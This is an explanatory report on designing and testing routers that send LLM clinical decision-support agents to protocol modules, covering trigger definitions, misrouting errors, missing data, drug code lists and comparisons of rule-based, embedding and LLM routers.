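# Routing LLM Agents to Clinical Protocols by Triggers: Design, Misrouting and Testing

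## What a protocol router does

Clinical decision support is software that takes in data about a patient and returns advice to the people giving care. Much of it is simple. In *Protocol-based computer reminders* (1976), McDonald reports a trial in which physicians at an outpatient clinic received computer reminders based on rules written in advance. If a patient was taking a diuretic, a drug that makes the body shed water and salts, the computer reminded the physician to check the patient's blood potassium level. Physicians who received reminders took the recommended action significantly more often than those who did not, regardless of experience.

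Newer systems use a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots, for part of this work. An LLM can extract facts from free-text notes, which fixed rules could not use. Some designers divide the system by clinical problem so that the model doesn't have to reason over all of medicine at once. A router then uses the patient's data to decide which part should handle the case.

### Protocols, modules, agents and triggers

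A protocol is a written set of steps for assessing or treating one clinical problem, with conditions for when it applies. For example, the NEXUS criteria help emergency doctors decide whether an injured patient needs neck imaging. The doctor checks for tenderness over the midline of the neck, a focal neurological deficit (such as weakness in one limb), reduced alertness, intoxication, and any other injury painful enough to distract the patient. Any one of these is a reason to recommend imaging, and a patient with none of them can go without it.

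A module is the software form of one protocol. It consists of the instructions, data fields, tools and output format that an agent receives when the router selects that protocol. *CDR-Agent* (Xiang, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) turned NEXUS and 14 other injury rules into modules, each with a short Python script and a list of variables and their definitions. For NEXUS, an LLM looks for the five findings in the clinical note, and the script then works out the recommendation.

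"Agent" is a looser term. *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* (Ahn, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that pursues a goal by observing information, choosing actions, using tools and updating its next steps from the feedback. In many designs, the LLM outputs a structured request, such as a call to a risk calculator, and the surrounding software runs the calculator and returns the result. *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (Dinc and Ardic, 2026) describes an agent for a 72-year-old with chest pain and raised troponin, a blood marker of heart muscle damage. The agent lists possible causes, retrieves guidelines, checks recent results and flags missing data. The paper presents this agent as an illustration, and nobody has validated it as a working system.

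In this report, a trigger is an observed clinical finding, or a pattern of findings, that should cause the router to select a module. *Putting Meaning into Meaningful Use* describes an older pneumonia tool that opened automatically when someone entered "cough" as the patient's main complaint. Some triggers are red flags, findings that suggest a dangerous condition and call for urgent assessment, such as a sudden severe headache. The decision support literature also uses the word for software events. *Beyond the threshold* summarises a taxonomy by Wright and colleagues in which a trigger is any event that invokes a rule, such as prescribing a drug.

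The router takes in the case and selects which modules, if any, will run. In *Vital Trace* (2026), a system for following patients over time, the router is itself an LLM with a short prompt. The prompt contains the patient's facts, a list of candidate rules, and an instruction to choose rules based only on those facts, up to a set number. The router outputs a list of rule identifiers with a brief reason and a confidence figure.

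A router can activate more than one module. *The Large Cancer Assistant (LCA)* (Marrakchi and Matei, 2026) describes a router that activates a set of cancer protocols from a catalogue. Any part of the system that cannot process its input triggers a request for more data. Such a request can serve as a fallback route, which is used when no module clearly applies. Other fallback routes include handing the case to a clinician or to a general assessment.

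### From hospital alerts to LLM agents

Hospital programmers have long attached triggers to rules. The *Arden Syntax*, a standard from the health-data organisation HL7, stores medical knowledge in "medical logic modules", each with enough knowledge for a single decision. Every module has a slot called "evoke" for the event that triggers it, and separate slots for the logic and the action. The standard's first version dates from April 1992, according to HL7's *The Arden Syntax for Medical Logic Systems* (2011). A later HL7 standard, CDS Hooks, lets a hospital's record system call outside decision support services at fixed points in the workflow. MITRE, an American research organisation, gives opening a patient's record and signing an order as examples. These events are coded, so the software can detect them without interpreting anybody's words.

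Emergency call-takers have always had to work from the caller's own words. In 1978 Jeff Clawson, medical consultant to the Salt Lake City Fire Department, developed 29 protocols with key questions for the caller, instructions to give before the ambulance arrived, and codes for the response. A working version came into use a year later, according to *Baby Steps* (Fraizer, 2013). The call-taker matches the caller's description to one of a fixed list of complaints (33, according to the Emergency Medicine Residents' Association, EMRA), then follows a script of yes/no questions.

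The first choice of protocol matters a good deal. Back pain and chest pain, for example, have separate protocols. *Increasing emergency number utilisation is not driven by low-acuity calls* analyses Berlin's 2021 data, in which most calls under the back-pain protocol were of low urgency and nearly all calls under the chest-pain protocol were of higher urgency. A caller with both pains could plausibly be assigned to either protocol.

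An LLM-based protocol router resembles both earlier systems. Like a call-taker, it often has to work from a patient's account in free text, and the protocol it selects is much like a medical logic module. Evidence from dispatch centres and older alerts is therefore relevant to LLM-based routers, although neither was designed for them.

### Why designers route

One reason to use a router is the length of the instructions. Xiang and colleagues report that over 700 clinical decision rules have been published. With a router, the model receives only the variables of the rules selected. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, selecting and running the rules took 1.22 seconds on synthetic notes and 1.16 seconds on real ones. The same LLM took 4.12 and 8.7 seconds when given the note and the list of available rules. Some of the time saved must come from the selection step, which compares texts numerically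 and makes no LLM call.

Designers also want exact rules to run as code. Ahn cites an evaluation by Goodell and colleagues in which purpose-built calculators made agents much more accurate at clinical calculations. LLaMA-based agents got 88% of answers wrong without the calculators and 16% with them, while the error rate of GPT-based agents fell from 64% to 4.8%. In *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to whole guidelines with a system called MedDEx. An LLM extracts the patient's facts, ordinary code follows the guideline's branches to a decision, and the LLM writes up the result. With the small model Qwen3-8B, MedDEx agreed with the reference conclusion on 96.3% of one benchmark, compared with 83.2% when the model applied the guideline by itself.

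On a second benchmark, MedDEx led the best competing method by less than half a percentage point, because the rules could leave several answers open. It did use less computation, making 2.0 model calls per case against 20.7 for a method in which several agents confer. All the models in these tests had seven or eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A stronger model may well follow a written guideline more faithfully, so the gap could narrow.

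Routing in code also makes decisions traceable. Given the same inputs, the code in MedDEx always takes the same path, and a reviewer can see which condition sent the patient where. But the trace begins only after the LLM has extracted the facts, and the code doesn't correct any the LLM got wrong. On the lung cancer cases, where the system had to work out the exact stage of the tumour from the record, MedDEx did better than every system it was compared with but got at most 31.9% right.

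A more serious limit for someone building a router is that Lu and colleagues gave every method the same guideline knowledge for each case. Their results support running a protocol as code once someone has chosen it, but don't show whether a router can choose the right one.

"Router" has another meaning in LLM work: a model router chooses which language model should answer a query. Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) observe in *MedRouter* that existing methods mainly try to balance answer quality against running cost, and *LLMRouter* (2026), a software toolkit, scores routers on that trade-off. MedRouter selects among six medical models based more on each model's knowledge than on its price. All of these routers send the same query whichever model they choose, but a protocol router changes what the agent asks. For example, a heart attack module may call for a heart tracing and a troponin test but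 not for a blood pressure reading in the other arm.

Most published protocol routers are prototypes tested on stored or written cases. Xiang and colleagues used 544 notes, 400 of which they generated from research tables with templates and an LLM. Marrakchi and Matei ran four technical scenarios, which checked that data moved through the system and that failures produced a request for more data. They did not test whether the selected protocol suited a real patient. Ahn concludes in a review that clinical agents need silent trials, among other studies, before they influence care. In a silent trial, the system runs on live cases and records its output without showing it to the people giving care.

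### A constructed patient

A hypothetical 60-year-old man comes to an emergency department with severe chest pain that began suddenly and spreads to his back. A nurse measures his systolic blood pressure (the higher number) at 160 mmHg in the right arm and 130 mmHg in the left.

The system has two modules that might apply. One covers heart attack, in which a blocked artery deprives part of the heart muscle of blood. The other covers aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the aorta, the body's main artery.

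His findings suggest dissection. The Royal College of Emergency Medicine's *Diagnosis of Thoracic Aortic Dissection in the Emergency Department* (2026) lists three relevant high-risk features: abrupt or severe pain, sharp or tearing pain that spreads to the back, and a difference in systolic pressure of more than 20 mmHg between the arms. His difference is 30 mmHg. Where dissection is possible and no other diagnosis is firm, the College recommends a CT scan for anyone with chest pain and at least one high-risk feature. The preferred scan is a CT aortogram, which uses injected dye to show the aorta. He would also score 2 on a risk score for dissection that the College describes as emerging evidence, with one point for the pain and one for the pressure difference. Any score above 1 should prompt the scan.

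The difficulty is that dissection is rare. According to the College, acute coronary syndrome, the group of conditions that includes heart attack, is 100 to 200 times as common. Doctors sometimes confuse the two. Schönbeck, Björkelund and colleagues (2025), in *A missed diagnosis of acute aortic syndrome*, reviewed 98 patients with dissection or a closely related condition at eight Swedish emergency departments. The departments initially missed the diagnosis in 16 patients, 7 of whom had a working diagnosis of acute coronary syndrome. One was a patient in their seventies with sudden chest pain spreading to the back, whose diagnosis took 19 hours. Early treatment with two antiplatelet drugs, which is standard for acute coronary syndrome, can be fatal in dissection, according to *Development and validation of identification models for aortic dissection*.

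Suppose clinicians have reviewed the constructed case and agreed that it needs only the dissection module. Any other selection is then misrouting. Another hospital might want both modules to run, since staff must also consider a heart attack. Which modules a case needs is a clinical judgement, and someone has to make it before anyone can count errors.

| Modules the router selects | Name of the error |
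|---|---|
| Dissection only | None |
| Neither | Missed trigger |
| Dissection and heart attack | False trigger |
| Heart attack only | Wrong module |

A missed trigger means that the router did not select a module the case needed, even if the nurse recorded both pressures correctly. A false trigger means that a module ran when the case did not need it. A wrong module is both errors at once, as when the heart-attack module ran instead of the dissection module.

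Recall and precision measure how often such errors happen across many patients. In another hypothetical example, 50 of 1,000 people with chest pain need the dissection module. The router selects it for 80 people, including 45 of those 50. Recall, which clinicians call sensitivity, is the share of people who needed the module for whom the router selected it, here 45 of 50, or 90%. Precision is the share of selections that were needed, here 45 of 80, or about 56%.

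A patient can need the dissection module without having a dissection. The College reports that centres which had tackled their missed diagnoses found a dissection in about 10% of scans. Many of the other patients also had high-risk features, so a router would have been right to send them to the module.

Each module needs its own figures, because a router can score well overall and still fail completely on one module. A router that sent every chest pain to the heart-attack module would, on the College's estimate of how common heart attack and dissection are, match the diagnosis in at least 99 of every 100 patients who had either condition, but its recall for the dissection module would be zero.

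## Writing the modules and their triggers

Before a router can select a module, someone has to write down when that module should run. Clinical guidelines supply most of the content, but they leave gaps that clinicians fill from experience. *MedGuideX* (2026) describes a system that turns guidelines into program code. For each recommendation, an LLM extracts the target population, the clinical condition, the recommended action and any exceptions. This is roughly the minimum that software needs. A module for a router must also state how old a measurement may be, when the module ends, and what happens if another module also applies.

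### The parts of a module

The table below shows an invented module for low blood pressure in intensive care. It assesses whether a patient needs a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. The module uses the mean arterial pressure (MAP), the average pressure over a heartbeat. Staff can estimate MAP by adding the systolic pressure to twice the diastolic pressure (the lower number) and dividing the sum by three.

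| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Population | Adults in intensive care |
| Exclusions | A vasopressor infusion is already running, or the agreed care plan rules one out |
| Trigger | MAP below 65 mmHg |
| Data | MAP; blood lactate in one version of the trigger |
| Maximum age | 30 minutes for MAP, 6 hours for lactate |
| End | MAP of 65 or more for a full hour, or a vasopressor infusion starts |
| Priority | Can run with other modules; if the patient is bleeding, the bleeding module's actions come first |

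The right cutoff depends on the population. Intensive care staff most commonly define low blood pressure as a MAP below 65 mmHg, according to *Targeting and monitoring mean arterial pressure in critical illness*, but definitions vary and little trial evidence supports the matching treatment target. *The Implementation Gap in Early Septic Shock Resuscitation* reports that the 2026 Surviving Sepsis Campaign guidelines suggest a target of 60 to 65 mmHg for adults aged 65 and older. A 70-year-old with a MAP of 62 mmHg may therefore be within his target range, but the trigger would still select this module. A hospital could write a separate version for older patients or accept the extra selections.

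*A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) provides an example of limits on the age of data. It introduces ICUGuardian, an LLM agent that reassesses intensive care patients every hour, and compares it with fixed rules drawn from guidelines. The rules accepted vital signs up to 4 hours old and laboratory results up to 24 hours old. Those limits may suit stored records with sparse readings, but they are too loose for a bedside monitor because blood pressure can fall within minutes.

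The end condition matters most for patients who hover around the cutoff. If one reading of 66 ended the module, the next dip would start it again. Under ICUGuardian's instructions, a single normal value does not establish recovery. A cruder solution is to block repeat alerts for a fixed time. In Yang and colleagues' tests, a simple threshold rule for single measurements issued 2,707 alerts and detected 148 of 206 events. A 12-hour block on repeats cut the alerts to 409 and missed only two more events. For criteria that combine several organs, the same block reduced detections from 148 to 122 of 175, so one setting may not suit every module.

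*CPGPrompt* (Deng, Martin and colleagues, 2026) turned guidelines into decision trees with the most urgent questions first. An LLM answers each question in turn, and the first "yes" determines the action. This works when a patient can have only one destination, but a mistaken "yes" near the top stops the system from reaching the later questions. ICUGuardian assesses each of its four target treatments separately and can alert for more than one. This design is better for a catalogue in which a patient may need two modules. The modules' priorities can then set the order of the actions without removing a module the patient needs.

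### One trigger written three ways

"MAP below 65" can mean several things in software:

- **Single reading:** the latest MAP is below 65.
- **Sustained:** the latest two readings, 15 minutes apart, are both below 65.
- **With rising lactate:** the latest MAP is below 65 and the latest lactate is higher than the one before it.

Yang and colleagues used two consecutive readings to define low-pressure events in their evaluation. Lactate can build up when tissues lack oxygen, and the argument for adding it is that pressure alone does not fully measure perfusion, the supply of blood to the tissues. *Septic shock in the era of precision medicine* describes a MAP target as a starting point and not a complete definition of perfusion.

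Here are the three versions on an invented series of readings from a pressure sensor connected to a patient's artery.

| Time | MAP | What happened | Single | Sustained | With lactate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | 76 | First lactate result: 1.4 mmol/L | No | No | No |
| 09:15 | 41 | Nurse opens the sensor to the air to reset its zero | Fires | No | Unknown |
| 09:30 | 75 | | No | No | No |
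| 09:45 | 62 | Nurse lowers the bed, leaving the sensor 15 cm above the heart | Fires | No | Unknown |
| 10:00 | 61 | Sensor still too high | Fires | Fires | Unknown |
| 10:15 | 74 | Nurse corrects the height | No | No | No |
| 10:30 | 64 | Pressure really falls | Fires | No | Unknown |
| 10:45 | 66 | Brief recovery | No | No | No |
| 11:00 | 60 | Nurse draws blood for a second lactate | Fires | No | Unknown |
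| 11:15 | 58 | | Fires | Fires | Unknown |
| 11:30 | 57 | Laboratory reports lactate of 2.9 mmol/L | Fires | Fires | Fires |

The single-reading trigger detects the real fall first, at 10:30, but it has already fired on both artefacts. The sustained trigger does not fire on the reading at 09:15. Disturbances from handling the line are often short. *Artificial arterial blood pressure artifact models*, for example, simulated a flush test of the sensor as lasting 5 to 20 seconds. But the error from a sensor at the wrong height lasts until someone notices it. A sensor 15 cm too high reads about 11 mmHg too low, and the sustained trigger fires on this error at 10:00. It then detects the real fall 45 minutes later than the single-reading trigger, because the reading of 66 interrupts the sequence.

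Yang and colleagues describe a real patient with a similar pattern, whose recorded MAP went from 64 to 67 and then to 60. ICUGuardian alerted at 64. After the drop to 60, it warned that the patient was likely to need a vasopressor again. This was about 79 minutes before staff restarted one. If those had been the only readings, the sustained trigger would not yet have fired.

The lactate version fired last, at 11:30. It didn't fire on the artefacts, but only because there was no second lactate result. According to *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, lactate can be high while blood pressure, heart rate and urine output are normal. If lactate had already been rising for some other reason, this version would have fired on both artefacts too.

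The lactate version's timing is also easy to misjudge in testing. Two of the three databases that Yang and colleagues used timestamp laboratory results with the time staff took the sample, which can be earlier than the time clinicians saw the result. If the invented series were replayed with sample times, the lactate version would seem to fire at 11:00, before the sustained version and half an hour before it could have fired on the ward.

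For this module, the sustained version is probably the best of the three, with lactate used to judge urgency. A signal check could remove some of the remaining artefacts. *AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients* cites an algorithm by Rinehart and colleagues that detected misplaced sensors and one kind of distorted pressure wave, with sensitivities of 92 to 99% and specificities of 74 to 99%. At 74% specificity, the algorithm would reject about a quarter of good signals, so using the check to prompt a nurse to look at the line would be safer than letting it cancel the trigger.

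### When a measurement is missing

Several entries in the table are "unknown" because nobody had measured a second lactate. A program that allows only "yes" and "no" has to record each of these as one or the other, and many programs record "no".

In *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026) used an LLM to translate British cancer guidelines into a logic language that treats any fact missing from the record as false. One of their example rules offers a CT scan to people who have an abnormal pancreas and do not have jaundice. If nobody has recorded whether the patient has jaundice, the program treats it as absent and the rule fires. Gupta and colleagues warn that a working system would have to distinguish absent findings from unknown ones.

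The opposite mistake is possible too. ICUGuardian's instructions forbid the agent from treating missing urine records as a sign that the patient has stopped producing urine.

Yang and colleagues' fixed rules offer a reasonable policy for missing data. An unknown condition could not satisfy a branch of a rule by itself, and a missing diagnosis usually did not exclude a patient. A router could also request the missing measurement, as it might have done for lactate at 10:30. A value past its maximum age should count as unknown too.

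Triggers that run as code also need their data in a fixed form. Lu and colleagues kept their guideline code unchanged but removed the steps that prepared its inputs, so that it ended up with a free-text profile and a cancer stage guessed by the LLM. Exact agreement with the treatment scenario in the clinicians' plans fell from 67.0% to 24.7%. The model was again small, and a stronger one might write better profiles.

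### From guideline text to code

Guidelines often list alternatives. One recommendation in Gupta and colleagues' set is to consider an urgent CT scan for people aged 60 and over with weight loss and any of seven other findings, including back pain, nausea and new-onset diabetes. Each of the seven is an OR branch. If a programmer joins them with "and", hardly anyone qualifies. If the programmer leaves one out, the rule still runs and looks plausible, but it misses every patient who has only that finding besides weight loss.

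Gupta and colleagues asked clinicians to compare the translated rules with the originals. The most common error was omitting a key part of an otherwise plausible rule, such as the word "urgent". For lung cancer, the clinicians rated about 55% of the translations correct. The LLM, Claude Opus 4.5, also lost the order of events when a guideline called for a scan before bile duct drainage. Deng and colleagues found that an LLM sometimes miscounted the criteria in "at least two of three" rules and was less precise with conditions about time. Newer models may make fewer of these errors, but a missing branch is hard to spot whether a person or an LLM wrote the rule.

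ICUGuardian addresses this with explicit instructions. An LLM called the planner reads guideline text and writes the conditions for starting each of four treatments, such as a vasopressor or a blood transfusion. Its prompt instructs it to "preserve every OR branch and its numeric cutoffs and required qualifiers exactly". It must not loosen or tighten a threshold, or copy the patient's current values into the plan as cutoffs. Under a second prompt, the LLM acts as a critic. It compares the plan with the guideline and rejects any treatment for which the plan omits a branch, changes a number or drops a qualifier. For platelets, for example, the guideline text requires a count below 50 together with bleeding or a high-risk procedure, so the plan can't use a general alert for counts below 100 instead.

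Yang and colleagues replayed 100 intensive care stays through ICUGuardian, which anticipated 48 of 61 treatment starts with 271 alerts. The same LLM working as a single agent anticipated 25, with 876 alerts. In 7 of the 13 cases that ICUGuardian missed, it had recorded the abnormality but judged that the criteria for treatment were not yet met. One patient's blood was clotting poorly, but the agent issued no alert for a plasma transfusion because it found no documented active bleeding. The replay left out free-text notes, where a doctor may have described bleeding. A strict qualifier can cause missed alerts when the agent lacks the data to check it.

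Yang and colleagues also ran the system without the planner on 50 of the stays, and it anticipated 36% of treatment starts instead of 84%. This is good evidence for having a written plan, but it doesn't show whether the instruction to preserve every branch matters, because removing the planner removed the whole plan and the criteria for deterioration.

A branch can also be included in the translated rules and still never fire. The fixed guideline rules in the same study had 40 branches, but seven produced all 1,285 alerts. Some of the others depended on findings such as agitation or retained secretions, for which the researchers had no structured data.

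Units can cause errors even when the logic is right. A lactate of 1.4 mmol/L is about 12.6 mg/dL. If two analysers report in different units and the software ignores this, an unchanged lactate seems to rise ninefold, and the lactate version of the trigger fires at the next low reading. Each data field should have a specified unit, and the software should convert or reject values in any other unit.

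### Code lists

A trigger or exclusion that mentions a type of drug usually relies on a list of codes, called a value set. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine faults in older rule-based tools, most of them caused by value sets that did not distinguish between the ways patients take a drug.

One alert was supposed to suggest treatment to smokers who were not already taking a drug to help them quit. Its list of such drugs included varenicline, which was then taken orally. In 2021 the US regulator approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes. The spray joined the list automatically, and the alert stopped appearing for smokers who used it. One of the researchers discovered this after seeing a Facebook advertisement for the spray. At several organisations, eye drops containing timolol, a beta-blocker, stopped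 alerts that recommended beta-blockers for heart patients.

Other lists made alerts fire wrongly. One alert recommended checking blood levels of cyclosporine, a test that transplant patients need but people using the drug as eye drops do not. Users left comments such as "cyclosporine is eye drops!", and the hospital corrected the list. Distinguishing drugs by route can also cause errors. One hospital's alert for duplicate drugs skipped any pair with different routes, so it did not fire when a patient received both an oral and an injected anticoagulant.

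The low-pressure module could fail in the same way. It excludes patients who are already receiving a vasopressor. Phenylephrine is a vasopressor when infused into a vein, but it is also sold as a nasal decongestant. If the exclusion list covered every form of the drug, the module would also exclude patients taking it for a blocked nose.

Three of the nine faults stopped an alert from firing, and the other six produced needless alerts or included the wrong patients. User comments exposed three of the needless alerts. Users can't comment on an alert they never see, so someone has to look for the missing ones. Wright and colleagues recommend searching for lists that mix drug forms acting on the whole body with forms acting locally, and notifying staff when a new form of a listed drug appears. The series can't show how common these faults are. The team has traced other faults to changed codes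 and system upgrades.

### Cases that no module covers

Some patients will match no trigger, and converting guidelines automatically can increase the number who don't. *MedGuideX* discards recommendations it cannot express as a condition and an action, and Gupta and colleagues' LLM produced no rule for some statements. The catalogue therefore needs a fallback route so that someone still assesses these patients.

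The fallback route needs testing too. Deng and colleagues wrote 30 headache cases that did not need referral. Their decision tree had an exit for such cases, but the reported precision of 82% implies that the system referred more than 20 of the 30. Many notes recorded that the patient denied a symptom, and the LLM tended to choose referral anyway.

Someone should also record each case that takes the fallback route, including the patient's findings, any missing data and the clinician's decision. Reviewers can then tell whether the case called for a new module, a wider trigger or a measurement that nobody took. They cannot find gaps in the catalogue from the recall figures for individual modules, because a patient whose problem has no module does not count towards any of them. Yang and colleagues did something similar to determine when each treatment in their test data had become necessary.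 If the evidence did not explain a treatment, they flagged the reason as unclear, sent the case for individual review and noted what information was missing.

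## Choosing how the router decides

Once the triggers are written, the designer still has to choose how the router compares them with a patient. Designers have used fixed rules, text similarity, an LLM's judgement and mixtures of these. The methods differ mainly in which parts of the record they use. The table applies each method to the fictional patient with sudden chest pain and different blood pressures in his two arms. The outcomes are illustrations, not test results.

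| Method | What it reads | How it could select the dissection module | How it could miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Coded fields | The difference between the arms is more than 20 mmHg | The nurse typed the second pressure into a note, so the field is empty |
| Text similarity | The note and a description of each module | Both texts mention sudden pain spreading to the back | The rest of the note is closer to the heart-attack description |
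| LLM's judgement | The note, any coded data in the prompt, and the list of modules | It connects the pain with the two pressures | It favours heart attack, which is far more common |
| Mixture | Different data at each step | An LLM extracts both pressures and a rule compares them | The LLM extracts only one pressure |

### Fixed rules

Fixed rules run almost instantly and, like guidelines written as code, are easy to trace. But they depend on a few fields being correct.

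*OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 26 tasks, none of them clinical. For each task, a router chose whether to call a tool, run code, split the task into parts or answer by reasoning alone. In 16 tasks, surface flags (short labels attached to the task) pointed to the right action. In the other 10, the flags were missing or misleading, but the written description made the right action clear.

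| Router | Correct when flags were right (of 16) | Correct when flags were missing or misleading (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same action | 4 | 2 |
| Flag matching | 16 | 0 |
| Simple text matcher | 14 | 10 |
| LLM (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 16 | 10 |

The text matcher compared the words of each description with a fixed sample text for each action, without using an LLM. It got all 10 difficult tasks right, so they were not hard for a router that used the description. Flag matching did worse than always choosing the same action.

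A clinical equivalent would be a router that uses only the complaint a nurse picked from a menu. If the nurse picked "back pain" for the constructed patient, the router would miss the chest pain described in the note.

The comparison is small, and the researchers labelled the tasks themselves. They also designed the 10 difficult tasks as a worst case for flag matching, so the score of 0 out of 10 is not an estimate of how often rules fail in practice. Ten tasks are also too few to distinguish the LLM's accuracy from the text matcher's, since even a perfect score has a 95% confidence interval of 72% to 100%.

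Rules work much better when their inputs are reliable measurements. In *AT-CXR*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built two routers for chest X-rays that might show pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs). Each router decided whether to accept a classifier's answer, run more checks or pass the image to a person. One ran the checks in a fixed order, and the other let an LLM choose the next check. Both used the same inputs and thresholds, and a fixed guardrail stopped them from immediately accepting a low-confidence answer or any answer about an unusual image.

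On 1,000 images, the rule-based router was 93.8% accurate and took 1.5 seconds per image, while the LLM router was 95.3% accurate and took 3.3 seconds. Accuracy varied by more than three percentage points between the five test rounds, so the LLM's lead could be due to chance. These routers chose checks rather than protocols, but the result supports trying a rule first wherever the trigger is a number the hospital already records.

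The simplest fixed route does not use the record. In one version of the Large Cancer Assistant, a clinician or another computer system declares which cancer protocols to run, and the router activates exactly those. This router can't misread a note, but it will repeat any mistake in the declaration. It suits a referral in which a clinician has already identified the problem. Marrakchi and Matei also specified a probabilistic route, which scores each protocol separately and activates every one whose score reaches a threshold, but they tested only the declared route.

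The probabilistic route requests more data when no protocol reaches the threshold, but not when a single wrong protocol does. A patient who scores above the threshold for the wrong cancer and just below it for the right one would therefore get the wrong module and no request for more data.

### Text similarity: CDR-Agent

CDR-Agent, the system of 15 injury rules by Xiang and colleagues, selects rules by text similarity. GPT-4o wrote a description of each rule, and clinicians checked them. An embedding model turns the patient's note and each description into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. The software compares these directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way.

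The router must then decide which scores are high enough. Xiang and colleagues compare each score with the other scores for the same note. They fit a normal distribution, or bell curve, to the 15 scores and select any rule whose score is unusually high. If no score stands out, the system selects none. Always taking the top three would select three rules even for a patient who needs none. A single cutoff for all notes is unreliable because some notes score higher than others against every rule.

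The paper gives the condition for selecting a rule as p(s | μ, σ²) > α, where s is the rule's score, μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the curve, and α is 0.05. The inequality looks reversed, because in an upper-tail test p is the probability of a score at least as high as s, and a score is unusual when p is below 0.05.

Suppose that the scores for one note have a mean of 0.76 and a standard deviation of 0.02. A rule that scores 0.81 is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and a score at least that high has a probability of about 0.006. For a rule that scores 0.77, the probability is about 0.31. The correct test selects the first rule, but the printed condition selects the second. Treating p as the height of the normal curve doesn't fix this, because the curve is highest near the mean. The mistake is probably only in the printed formula, since CDR-Agent's results on synthetic notes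 would be hard to explain if the software worked this way. Anyone rebuilding the method from the paper would need to correct it.

Even the corrected test is unreliable with 15 rules. If no rule applies and the scores behave like independent draws from one bell curve, the chance that at least one falls in the curve's top 5% is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%. The router would then select a rule for roughly half of the patients who need none. It also can't select many rules at once, because several high scores raise the mean and widen the curve. At most four of 15 scores can ever be more than 1.64 standard deviations above their mean. Xiang and colleagues found that scoring many random excerpts of each note, which provides more data for fitting the curve, generally improved selection but took longer.

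After selection, an LLM extracts the variables that each selected rule needs, leaving out any value the note does not make clear. Exclusion rules then remove rules that do not suit the patient, such as a children's head-injury rule for an adult. The published workflow does not then return to selection, so if only the children's rule passed the similarity test, the adult is left with no rule.

Finally, the software converts the values to the right data types, runs each remaining rule's Python script and collects the recommendations. If a script fails, an error message prompts someone to check the earlier steps.

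#### Missing values

In their automated tests, Xiang and colleagues filled each missing variable with a "negative" default, a value that does not trigger a recommendation such as a scan. They did this to stop the LLM from inventing values that would lead to needless scans.

For NEXUS, the neck-imaging rule, the script sets any missing finding to false. Suppose a note says that a woman fell from a ladder and has neck pain, but records no examination. The script treats all five of the rule's findings as absent and returns "Imaging not necessary". But NEXUS rules out the need for a scan only when someone has checked for all five. In the pancreas example from the British cancer guidelines, a missing fact made a rule fire, whereas here missing facts suppress a recommendation, and the output looks the same as a properly reasoned "no". Xiang and colleagues suggest that in practice clinicians could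 supply the missing information, which is much safer.

#### Results on synthetic and real notes

Xiang and colleagues compared CDR-Agent with the same LLM, GPT-4o, given the note and all the rules in one prompt.

| Measure | Synthetic: CDR-Agent | Synthetic: LLM alone | Real: CDR-Agent | Real: LLM alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match of selected rules | 0.983 | 0.420 | 0.513 | 0.426 |
| F1 for selected rules | 0.994 | 0.735 | 0.592 | 0.608 |
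| Sensitivity of recommendations | 0.983 | 0.818 | 0.683 | 0.936 |
| Specificity of recommendations | 0.687 | 0.708 | 0.983 | 0.652 |

The synthetic notes were easy to route. Each described a child with a head or abdominal injury in about 98 tokens (words or parts of words), had exactly one correct rule and left nothing out. The 144 real notes were more than twice as long on average. The label "real" is slightly loose, since about a third of them came from a collection of medical exam questions. About 37% of the 144 notes needed no rule, and the rest needed an average of 2.83 rules.

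On the real notes, CDR-Agent selected exactly the right set only about half the time, even though the scoring was lenient. A selection counted as correct if it matched any one clinician's answer, and the clinicians who labelled the notes agreed with each other 80% of the time on average.

CDR-Agent scored slightly worse than the LLM alone on F1, which combines precision and recall and gives credit for a partly correct selection. CDR-Agent got the whole set right more often, but it was no better at finding the individual rules that patients needed. GPT-4o is also far behind current models. A newer LLM would probably do better with the full list of rules, while CDR-Agent's selection step would not change, because it doesn't use an LLM.

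The sensitivity figures count only correctly selected rules, so they leave out recommendations missed because the router failed to select the right rule. Suppose 100 rules should each have recommended a scan, and the router selected 60 of them. At the published sensitivity of 0.683, the system would recommend about 41 scans, so patients would get only 41% of the recommendations they needed, not 68%. For the real notes, the researchers also used GPT-4o's inference about whether each patient had received the scan as the reference. A scan that a patient had but did not need would therefore count as one the system should have recommended.

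The embedding method may explain part of the drop on real notes. It averages over the whole text, so one sentence about a sore neck has little effect on the score of a long note about something else. Abbreviations are also a problem. Exact match on the real notes improved by 4% when Xiang and colleagues added synonyms, such as "DRF" for distal radial fracture, to the descriptions. Similarity also reflects what a text is about more than what it asserts, so "no neck tenderness" may score almost as high as "neck tenderness". This matters little when choosing a rule that includes questions about the neck anyway, but it would be a serious fault in a trigger meant to fire only when the tenderness is present.

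### An LLM's judgement

An LLM can recognise paraphrases and negation, and connect findings that no rule combines. The cost of using one depends on how the designer puts the question.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared three routing methods in RubricsTree, a system that grades a health chatbot's answers against more than 100 yes/no criteria. Its router selects the criteria that apply to a user's question, which is similar to selecting modules from a catalogue. Text similarity agreed with the experts' labels 61.25% of the time and took 3.2 seconds, but it had trouble with pairs such as "shortness of breath" and its medical term, "dyspnea". Asking an LLM about each criterion separately raised agreement to 76.14% but took 64.2 seconds.

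The third method arranges the criteria in a tree. The LLM starts with broad categories and opens only the branches it classifies as relevant. Agreement was 80.61%, and the average time was 5.6 seconds. The researchers dropped a fourth method, a single prompt containing every criterion, because the LLM's output often did not follow the required structure.

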